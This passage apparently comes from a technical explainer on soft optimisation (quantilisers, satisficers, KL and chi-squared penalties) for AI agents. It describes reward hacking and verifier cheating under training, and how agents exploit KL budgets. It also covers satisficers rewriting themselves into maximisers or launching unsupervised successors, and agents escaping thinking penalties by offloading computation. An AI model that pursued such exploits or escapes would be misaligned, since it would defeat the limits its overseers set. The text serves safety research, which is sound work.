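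| 0.5 | 0.2% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 8.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.0 | −90.0 |

The agent mostly picks mediocre plans if q is too high, and picks exploits if q is too low. Designers who see only the proxy score would have reason to keep lowering q, because doing so never makes the score worse. *Embedded Agency* warns of this, describing the risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance until a "possibly sudden" failure.

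There may also be no good value of q, because the proxy can be too poor for a softer rule to help. If we replace the good plans with mediocre ones, exploits are the only way to score highly, and every reduction in q makes the true result worse.

We could instead let the agent choose among all plans that score close to the best, whatever share of the base distribution they make up. In the example, a margin of 20% below the top score includes the good plans along with the exploits, and gives the same result as q = 0.1. The designers don't need to know how common good plans are. But a margin of 10% includes only exploits, and this rule sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a plan can become than it is under the base distribution.

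Capping the score works better here. If no plan can score more than 8, the exploits tie with the good plans. Turner and Tadepalli define quantilising so that plans tied at the boundary share the probability in proportion to how common they are in the base, so the agent picks an exploit only 1% of the time, however small q is. Carey's version allows any order among ties, so it could still rank the exploits first. The cap helps only because ordinary plans can reach it, so it suits easy tasks such as making one paperclip with existing machinery.

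### What designers must know about the errors

Carey works out when quantilising gives the best guarantee. An action's true value is its proxy score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designers know that when people behave ordinarily, the hidden part lowers the true value by at most k on average. This assumes that people take care of things when they act even if they forget to mention them in the objective. The best rule then depends on how large the hidden part can be.

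| Possible hidden part | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive, but any loss is possible | Quantiliser | its proxy score − k/q |
| Never below −c, but any gain is possible | Maximiser or imitator | top score − c, or the base's score − k |
| Any gain or loss | Imitator | the base's score − k |

The imitator is the quantiliser with q = 1. In the last case it is the only rule with any guarantee, because every other rule takes some action more often than people do and another less often. An adversary can assign a huge loss to the first action and a huge gain to the second, sized so that they cancel out for people but not for the agent.

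Even when the hidden part is never positive, quantilising isn't always better than imitation. Let k be the average hidden cost of ordinary human fundraising, in thousands of pounds. On the fundraising menu with q = 0.5, the quantiliser is guaranteed 6.0 − 2k and the imitator 4.6 − k, so the quantiliser has the better guarantee only if the average hidden cost is below about £1,400. The average cost of the campaign's loan is well below that, but the road charge for the sponsored run is well above it.

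An agent with broad influence could do a great deal of unforeseen good or harm, so it belongs in the last row. Quantilising is easier to defend for narrow tasks, where the best that can happen is roughly what the proxy measures.

### Setting q from the proxy's reliability

If hidden effects can only be losses, designers can also use the formula in the first row to choose q. They estimate k, calculate the quantiliser's proxy score minus k/q for each q, and choose the q with the highest result. They can let the agent optimise harder when the proxy is more reliable on ordinary behaviour.

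In the example with exploits, k is 0.1% × 100 = 0.1. Subtracting 0.1/q from each proxy score gives exactly the true values in the table, because the exploits have the highest scores, which is the worst case. The designers would pick q = 0.1 without knowing what the exploits are or that they exist. They would make the same choice for any k between 0.002 and about 0.6. For larger k, imitation has the better guarantee.

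To estimate k, people could carefully evaluate a random sample of ordinary plans and compare the results with the proxy's scores. But a sample of 1,000 plans would miss the rare exploits 37% of the time. Designers who then assumed k was zero would set q as low as they could and get −90.

A more careful designer would use an upper limit for k instead of the measured average. If 1,000 plans show no errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of ordinary plans have one. If no error can exceed 100, k is then at most 0.3, and q = 0.1 is still the right choice. But if a single error could cost a million, k might be as high as 3,000, and the designer would have to fall back on imitation. The method therefore needs a limit on how bad one failure can be.

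If the designers knew that the proxy was unreliable only for the very highest scores, they could skip the top 0.1% and draw from the rest of the top 10%, which in this example contains only good plans. Without that knowledge, skipping the top 0.1% gives no better guarantee, because the errors might lie just below it.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilisers in 2019 on three simulated games whose proxies were wrong on purpose.

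| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | how far the robot leans forward | stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | the game's score | the score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

For each game, Carey trained one neural network to imitate all the demonstrations and others to imitate only those that scored highest on the proxy, with values of q down to 0.01. For comparison, a reinforcement-learning agent maximised the proxy.

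The maximiser exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers did better than the maximiser every time.

The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there could only be a penalty.

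Carey notes that the theorems assume an exact quantiliser, while these networks only approximated one from a limited number of demonstrations. The top 1% was about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and fewer than 4 in Video Pinball, so too little data may explain part of the pattern. The networks were also small by today's standards, and the results may not carry over to current models. But in these games, most of the improvement over the maximiser came from copying people, and ranking their behaviour by the proxy clearly improved results further only in Hopper.

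## Does that protection last over many decisions and in trained policies?

Taylor's limit covers a single draw from a base distribution. Most useful agents make many choices in a row, and each choice affects what they can do next. Developers also rarely build an exact quantiliser. They usually train a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) and penalise it for straying from a reference model. The limit is weaker in both cases.

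### The factor multiplies

Suppose an agent works in steps and quantilises afresh at each one, over the actions that people might take next. Each action can become up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so a particular sequence of T actions can become up to

(1/q)^T

times as likely. With q = 0.1, six steps allow a million-fold increase.

An agent can reach this limit. Suppose a fundraising drive has six steps, and at each step one person in ten would take out another loan, whatever happened before. People would then borrow at all six steps in one drive in a million. If borrowing always has the top score, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 borrows every time. Each loan is fairly ordinary, but a rule applied to each step separately can't take into account how rare six in a row is.

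Taylor's limit on expected harm also holds for the total over many decisions if the decisions are separate and their harms add up. Problems arise when choices build on one another, as they do when an agent gathers resources. According to MIRI, Taylor's analysis found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Designers could set one limit for the whole run and divide it among the steps. If no run of 100 steps may become more than 100 times as likely, each step can raise the likelihood by a factor of at most 100^(1/100) ≈ 1.047, so q is about 95.5%. The agent can then discard only the worst 4.5% of its options at each step.

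It is better to quantilise once, over whole policies. The agent draws a complete policy from the top 1% and follows it to the end, so the factor of 100 applies only once, however long the task is. The table compares these rules for a task in which the scores of ordinary actions are normally distributed and independent across steps. Gains are measured in standard deviations of a single step's score.

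| Rule | Largest increase in a run's probability | Average gain over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1% at every step | 10²⁰⁰-fold | 267 |
| q = 95.5% at every step | 100-fold | 9.9 |
| q = 1% for the whole run | 100-fold | 27 |

Quantilising whole runs gains nearly three times as much as quantilising each step under the same guarantee, but it needs a base distribution over policies, which is hard to get. A policy covers every situation that could arise, while a record of somebody doing a job shows only what they did in the situations that did arise. Even with ten situations and ten actions in each, there are ten billion deterministic policies. For a year-long project, there may be too few human examples for a meaningful top 1%.

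### Limiting how often the agent visits each state

Another approach, quantilal control, limits how often the agent reaches each state, rather than how likely it is to follow each sequence of actions. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an exact algorithm for doing this in a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The model has a finite set of states, each with a reward, and every action leads to new states with known probabilities. Later rewards count for less.

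Each state may also have a hidden penalty, which is never negative. The designers know only that a trusted reference policy σ incurs an average penalty of at most 1. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy. The quantilal policy π is therefore the one that maximises

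average reward − η × (the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states s),

where η is the weight that the designers give to the hidden penalty.

How much protection this gives depends on what a state records. In the borrowing example, suppose the state includes the number of loans so far. People reach "six loans" once in a million drives, so an agent that always reaches that state has a ratio of about a million and incurs a large penalty. If the state records only whether the latest action was a loan, people are in that state 10% of the time, and an agent that always borrows has a ratio of only 10. The guarantee holds either way, but in the second case it rests on the assumption that a sixth loan does no more harm than a first.

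The agent doesn't need to remember how it reached its current state. We can replace any policy that uses memory with one that depends only on the time and the current state, and that takes each action with the old policy's average probability at that time in that state. Both policies then have the same chance of being in each state at every step. Rewards and penalties depend only on the state, so both policies get the same score. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, the policy can ignore the time as well. It may still have to randomise, because always taking the same action could make the agent visit some state too often.

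A computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The worst-case penalties come from a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, whose unknowns are the penalty and the long-run value of each state. To recover the policy, the basic algorithm goes through the actions in each state. It requires the agent to take each action with some minimum probability, solves the program again, and finds the highest minimum that doesn't lower the result. This gives a policy as close to quantilal as the designers like. Kosoy later showed how to compute an exactly quantilal policy, also in polynomial time.

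The difficulty is the number of states. An environment described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ states, and someone has to know the transition probabilities for all of them. With this method, quantilising is hardly harder than ordinary planning, but planning by listing states is already impossible in most real environments.

### What a KL penalty allows

Developers of language models often use a cheaper anchor. They train the model to maximise

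average reward − β × KL(P‖D),

where P is the trained model's distribution over answers and D is that of the reference model, usually the same model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far P has moved from D:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/D(x)), summed over all answers x.

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, and that target then serves as a budget.

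A quantiliser limits the largest ratio P(x)/D(x), while a KL budget limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. A 1% quantiliser makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under D, so its KL divergence from D can't exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. But another policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats can make some answers far more than 100 times as likely.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 1/1,000,000, and training raises this to a. The cheapest way to do so is to scale all harmful answers by one factor and all other answers by another, which costs

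KL = a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

For a = 0.38, this gives

0.38 × ln 380,000 + 0.62 × ln 0.62 ≈ 4.88 − 0.30 = 4.58 nats.

The 1% quantiliser can give the harmful answer at most 1 time in 10,000, but a policy with a KL budget of the same size can give it about 38% of the time.

That is what the budget permits, not what training will necessarily produce. The distribution that maximises the penalised objective is

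P(x) = D(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule with β as its temperature, except that it starts from the reference model instead of treating all options alike. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.217 this factor is 100, the same as for the 1% quantiliser. With β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, which offers no protection against a one-in-a-million answer.

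*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also derives that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the share of cheats among accepted answers is the same at the optimum as in the reference model. All accepted answers get the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If the reference model solves a coding problem 20% of the time and passes the tests by cheating 1% of the time, 1 in 21 accepted answers is a cheat, both before training and at the optimum. But cheats can still rise from 1% to nearly 5% of all answers, because the trained model passes almost every time.

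Real training may not reach that optimum. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with automatic checks, such as software tests, that sometimes accept wrong answers ("cheats"). The share of cheats can grow during training because an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour cheats even more. If K is the KL divergence from the reference model in nats, the probability of cheating can change by at most √(K/2). At K = 4.6 this limit is 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. The change is guaranteed to stay within ten percentage points only if K is 0.02 or less.

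The penalty also doesn't control the direction of the change. Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds in which the checker accepts the same answers, but the correct answers in one are the cheats in the other. Training looks identical in both, so an update that reduces cheating in one reduces correct answers in the other. No penalty based only on the checker's verdicts and the reference model can therefore guarantee less cheating without a loss of correct answers. Extra information can help, though. In their language model experiment, correctness fell as the checker's reward rose, until they added a correction based on audits of some accepted answers.

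### When the anchor is an imitation

So far, we have assumed that the reference model behaves in ways people trust. In practice, it is a learned imitation of that behaviour, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can make the penalty ineffective.

Training an imitator to make KL(people‖imitator) small ensures that it gives some probability to everything people do, but it can still give some to things they never do. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 0.5% of the time. KL(people‖imitator) can then be only 0.005 nats. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent sometimes presses the button.

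Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose something happens that has never happened before. There is then a policy with nearly the highest achievable utility whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than a constant times

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ).

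Here K(·) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its argument. U is the utility function, E is the new event, v is the utility the policy must exceed, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of fixed code.

The proof takes any program that explains the human data and adds an instruction to pursue U once E has happened. If the instruction adds 100 bits, the new program has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the old one. More human data can't lower that ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until E happens. The imitator therefore always assigns some probability to the switch, and the agent can exploit this by diverging from the imitator once, by about 100 bits, or 69 nats. After that, it can pursue U indefinitely with almost no further divergence.

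Sixty-nine nats is a large divergence for one short conversation, so the theorem is most worrying for agents that act for a long time. The KL divergence of a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a penalty that permits 0.01 nats per action permits 69 nats over about 7,000 actions. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

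They also ran a test with a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and was rewarded according to how positive an automatic sentiment classifier scored a student's replies to be. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's anchor, or reference model. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation, which was 256 tokens (small pieces of text) long.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of its budget at the start, after which staying silent used little more because Mixtral readily continued the pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the untrained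 teacher over the 10-nat one 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. But a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, and the theorem's imitator is an ideal that can't be computed. The experiment supports the claim that agents can exploit simple behaviours that an imitator hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't show that those behaviours will include seizing control.

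The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which uses several plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 3%, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0%, and an agent with any finite KL budget can never take it. As long as one of the models is correct, the agent stays at least as close to people as the budget requires. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help the rest of the time. In theory it asks less and less often, but nobody knew how to build a practical version when the paper appeared.

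### Errors with heavy tails

A perfect imitator wouldn't remove every problem, because the reward may be enormously wrong. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

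The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but gives answers with a reward above t slightly more often. If it does so with probability 10/t, those answers contribute at least 10 to its average reward. The table shows the resulting penalty for departing from the reference model in two cases: a heavy tail, where the reference model gives such answers with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where it does so with probability e⁻ᵗ.

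| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL with heavy tail | KL with exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent can get the same improvement in proxy reward while departing less and less from the reference model, by using rarer and more extreme answers. True utility hardly changes if it is light-tailed, because the agent behaves like the reference model nearly all the time. "Catastrophic" here means that optimising achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

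A threshold rule can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent accepts only answers whose proxy score exceeds t. If the proxy's errors are independent of true utility and have a much heavier tail, the average true utility of accepted answers returns to the reference model's average as t rises, since almost every accepted answer passed because of its error. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, that average instead grows without limit, provided true utility has no upper limit.

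Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So heavy tails were probably not a problem for those models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The errors were probably not independent of the true utility, so light tails alone don't explain why KL penalties have worked.

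### Penalties closer to a quantiliser

A penalty can deal with rare, extreme answers if it grows faster with the ratio P(x)/D(x). The Rényi divergence has a setting α that controls this:

D_α(P‖D) = ln(Σ P(x)^α · D(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's, which is the ratio a quantiliser limits. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) responds to the result on heavy tails with a penalty of this kind. For α above 1, a fixed limit on this divergence rules out unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones.

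The case α = 2 is equivalent to limiting the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖D) = Σ P(x)²/D(x) − 1.

If no option straddles its boundary, a quantiliser has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1, which is 99 for q = 1%. The table shows the highest probability a harmful answer can reach under each limit.

| Probability under the reference | 1% quantiliser | Chi-squared of 99 | KL of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
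| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how a chi-squared penalty can protect the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero in the situations and actions that a base policy produces. If both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

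true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

In the earlier example where 0.1% of ordinary plans are exploits, the correlation is about 0.41. For the quantiliser with q = 0.1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 2.2 points over ordinary behaviour, and the actual gain is 4.5. For q = 0.01, the formula does not guarantee any gain, and the quantiliser does worse than people.

However, the designers have to know r, and rare errors are as much of a problem here as when choosing q. If their sample happened to contain no exploits, they would set r to 1, and the recommended penalty would disappear.

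Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, much as quantilal control does. In one example, a simulated insulin pump has a proxy reward for saving money. A policy that always gives slightly less insulin than the base policy stays close to it at every step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a general guarantee for tasks with many steps.

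They tested the penalties in five environments. In the table, higher numbers are better, and each figure is the median of five training runs.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
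| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the agent always did much worse than the base policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks it gave little or no improvement over the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on visits did better in all four tasks with many steps. The chatbot gives a single answer, so penalising visits is the same as penalising actions. Chi-squared had a small advantage there, but it was less than the variation between KL runs.

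These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for the true reward, which designers usually can't measure. The chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess would probably matter less. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation assumption, so it too relies on the proxy being informative about ordinary behaviour.

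## Will a softly optimising agent stay that way?

A guarantee about a soft decision rule holds only while the agent uses that rule. An agent that can write software may be able to rewrite itself, build a successor or start another program to do its job. Each of these actions has an expected utility, and the decision rule applies to it as it does to any other option.

### Armstrong's argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a self-improving satisficer has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. The argument has four premises:

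1. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same abilities, because the maximiser always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. So if the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, becoming a maximiser that could carry out the same strategy reaches it too.
3. For a self-improving agent, the rewrite may be simpler than the strategy.
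4. The satisficer's rule accepts anything that reaches the threshold and makes no exception for rewrites.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless designers very carefully ban every variant of this move.

Premise 1 can fail if other agents punish an agent for being a maximiser, as Armstrong mentions, or if the rewrite costs money. But the argument still works as long as the maximiser's result meets the satisficer's threshold. On the fundraising menu, a maximiser scores 10. If the rewrite costs £3,000 in programmers' fees, the result is 7, which a satisficer with a threshold of 6 still accepts.

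Whether premise 3 holds depends much more on the agent. A programming agent may find it easy to rewrite itself, while a delivery scheduler that can't change its own code doesn't have that option. An agent that can't rewrite itself might still build a separate maximiser. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the more realistic danger, since the maximiser may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has met its goal.

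### Does a satisficer "want" this?

Usually it doesn't. If staying a satisficer also reaches the threshold, the agent is indifferent between the two. But indifference gives little protection when the agent chooses repeatedly. Suppose we add "become a maximiser" to the fundraising menu. Four plans now reach the threshold of 6, so a satisficer that picks uniformly chooses the rewrite a quarter of the time. If it picks a plan every month, the chance that it is still a satisficer after a year is

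(3/4)¹² ≈ 3%.

Even if a satisficer has 99 harmless plans and only one that would rewrite it as a maximiser, it has about an 11% chance of switching within a year. Once it has switched, it won't switch back, because that would lower its expected utility from 10 to about 8.

The word "want" fits the Boltzmann-rational agent better, because that agent favours high-scoring options. At temperature T = 2, it chooses the rewrite about 39% of the time.

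A satisficer may also have to rewrite itself as a maximiser to meet its threshold. A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips who enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, which she can refuse to get 10 instead. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected utility as a satisficer is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Sally therefore has to become a maximiser before the toss to meet her threshold.

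Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a complete policy in advance, such as "refuse the first prize". A maximiser would follow that policy in this game. But with a threshold of 8.5, both policies would be acceptable, and she could choose either.

### Approving of the same rule, and of no other

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it can approve of a successor that uses the same decision rule, and reflectively stable if it approves only of such successors. A satisficer is consistent, because it will accept another satisficer, but it isn't stable, because it may also accept a maximiser.

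Armstrong disagrees about the first part. *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) says satisficers "aren't even reflectively consistent", since they sometimes prefer to become maximisers. Each claim is right about different situations. A satisficer approves of another satisficer if it expects the other to reach the threshold. It expects this on the fundraising menu but not in Sally's game.

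A stable goal can still be unsafe, though. For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips has a stable goal, because it will normally build only successors that also care about paperclips.

At least one other rule has the same problem. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds a better one. Becoming a maximiser may well count as better than its current policy. The entry leaves open the problem of finding a rule that suits an agent with limited computing power and is at least consistent, and preferably stable.

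Rejecting options that score too high doesn't reliably exclude maximisers. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) considers an agent that must keep its expected utility within a range. If the range is 4 to 6, running a maximiser that scores 10 is unacceptable. But a coin toss between running that maximiser and doing nothing, which scores 0, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent may take it. Armstrong acknowledges that the design doesn't exclude an extreme policy mixed with deliberate inefficiency.

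### When is a tool a maximiser?

A direct ban has to define what the agent may not build. Programs that find the shortest route or the cheapest delivery schedule maximise, but nobody would want to forbid them. The agent's own code will also contain many small searches, in which taking the best result is often as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital warns that even an agent that hardly modifies itself might create "non-satisficing chunks" of machinery inside itself or in its environment.

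*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a current example. It separates a coding agent's fixed language model from its scaffold, the changeable software around the model. The agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation, then reuses the script in later rounds. This lets it check, and so deliver, patches that it couldn't before. A ban on changing the model would not prevent this, because the model stays the same.

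The important factors are probably how much the new program can affect and how hard it searches. A route planner searches hard, but it can only return a route. An agent with a bank account and permission to run code can do far more, and there is no obvious point between the two where a tool becomes a successor.

### Why a quantiliser might resist

A satisficer's rule ignores how unusual it is to build a maximiser, but a quantiliser's rule takes this into account. Under the 1/q limit, a quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely as a person to build one, so it can rarely do so if people hardly ever do.

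A quantiliser can also apply its limit to outcomes, taking as its base what would happen if it did nothing. If q = 1%, it can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base, so a one-in-a-billion chance can rise to at most one in 10 million. It therefore can't hand the job to a successor that would make such an outcome nearly certain, as a maximiser might by pushing towards it with all its ability.

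These arguments assume that strong optimisers are rare in the base distribution. That was a natural assumption in 2015, when MIRI announced Taylor's paper, but it is much less natural if the base distribution is the behaviour of software engineers who launch AI agents every day. The table shows how often a quantiliser may launch a strong optimiser, depending on how often people do.

| Share of ordinary plans that launch a strong optimiser | Limit with q = 50% | Limit with q = 10% | Limit with q = 1% |
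|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The quantiliser will often reach these limits, because strong optimisers are good at raising the score and so plans that use them will tend to rank near the top.

The engineers' precautions may not carry over either. Suppose 20% of their plans launch an agent, and one launch in 20 gives the agent unrestricted access to the company's systems. Unrestricted launches then make up 1% of all plans. If they score highest, a quantiliser with q = 1% launches an unrestricted agent every time. Limiting outcomes instead of actions doesn't help much, because the outcomes that the engineers' agents usually bring about are no longer rare.

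It would be hard to avoid this by copying only sensible people. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating to a capable but somewhat misaligned agent can be rational, because the agent's greater reach may lead to better opportunities. Some engineers already let agents improve themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code, in a search that favours versions with higher benchmark scores. A quantiliser that imitated the people running such experiments would quite likely run them too.

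Designers could use records from before AI agents became common, but then the quantiliser would lose much of what makes current engineers productive. They could instead remove launches of maximisers from the base distribution, but that requires a definition of a maximiser, which we don't have. So the claim that quantilisers resist launching maximisers is true for some base distributions, but it is becoming less true for those drawn from ordinary technical work.

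### Learning what is safe to draw from

Abram Demski's recursive quantilisation tries to learn a safe base distribution instead of fixing one in advance. In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), the agent quantilises over question-answering systems, each of which can also give an opinion on what a safe distribution is and how to judge other systems. The process works as follows:

1. People provide a first safe distribution over such systems and a first way of scoring them.
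2. The agent quantilises, which gives a new distribution over systems.
3. It draws two systems from the result, and asks one for a scoring rule and the other for a safe distribution.
4. It quantilises again with those answers, and repeats until another round changes nothing.

Each system is scored by a separately drawn one, which has a chance to detect the first system's mistakes. In the practical version, a model learns after each round to approximate the distribution using less compute.

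Demski then gives reasons to doubt the whole approach. One is that every round can multiply the risk until the bound is useless, as happens when an agent quantilises afresh at each step of a task. The process could still be safe if every round made the systems much better at recognising catastrophes. For example, if the first round had a 0.01% risk and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 0.02%. But Demski didn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

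Random choices may also make the agent's values drift. A bad scoring rule selects bad systems, which then propose the next scoring rule, and nothing necessarily corrects the error. Many other value systems may be as coherent as ours and as good at preserving themselves. If the first distribution contains more systems with those values than with ours, catastrophe is more common than the target outcome, and no choice of q fixes that.

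A follow-up comment suggests drawing only systems close to the current one. This requires less of the base distribution, since only small changes have to be safe. But "close" is hard to define. A system could give nearly the same answers as its predecessor and differ only in preferring a successor with the opposite values.

### Charging an agent for thinking

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) makes a proposal that needs no special soft rule. It starts from the fact that a real agent is embedded in its environment. The agent thinks on physical chips, so its utility function can include a penalty for thinking.

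Kinniment compares this to a machine that prints tickets with random values between 0 and 1. Each ticket costs c, and the player can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth x, one more ticket raises that value by (1 − x)²/2 on average. The player should therefore stop once

x ≥ 1 − √(2c).

If each ticket costs 0.02, the player stops at the first one worth at least 0.8. Similarly, a maximiser that must use computing to find each plan behaves like Simon's satisficer and takes the first plan that is good enough. Kinniment suggests that this behaviour might be reflectively stable by default, since the agent is a maximiser throughout and has no softer rule to discard. Once further thought uses more computing than it is worth, the agent's best option may even be to switch itself off.

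The weak point is the way the penalty measures thinking. An agent could avoid the penalty by moving its computation elsewhere, or by building a copy of itself that the penalty doesn't cover. It is hard to write a penalty that covers every successor's thinking without also covering all the thinking that people do later.

Kinniment replies that even a poor penalty may partly protect against its own loophole, because an agent that stops early may never come across it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is an escape of this kind, and the agent takes the first plan that is an escape or is worth at least 0.8. It then escapes about 0.5% of the time. If thinking takes so little effort that the bar rises to 0.99, it escapes about 9% of the time.

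This works only if the agent doesn't know how valuable the plans it hasn't drawn could be. If it knows that one plan in 1,000 is an escape worth more than 21, then the expected gain from another draw exceeds the 0.02 it loses by drawing, even when it already has a perfect ordinary plan. It will therefore keep searching until it finds an escape.

The risk of escape also grows with the number of decisions. If the chance is 0.5% per decision, an escape becomes more likely than not after about 140 decisions. Kinniment notes that with any constant nonzero chance per step, the probability of reverting to full maximising approaches 1. Partial escapes reduce the effort of thinking, which makes further escapes easier to find, so the change could be sudden. Kinniment didn't expect a straightforward version of soft optimisation to keep real agents mild.

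### What a proof of stability would have to show

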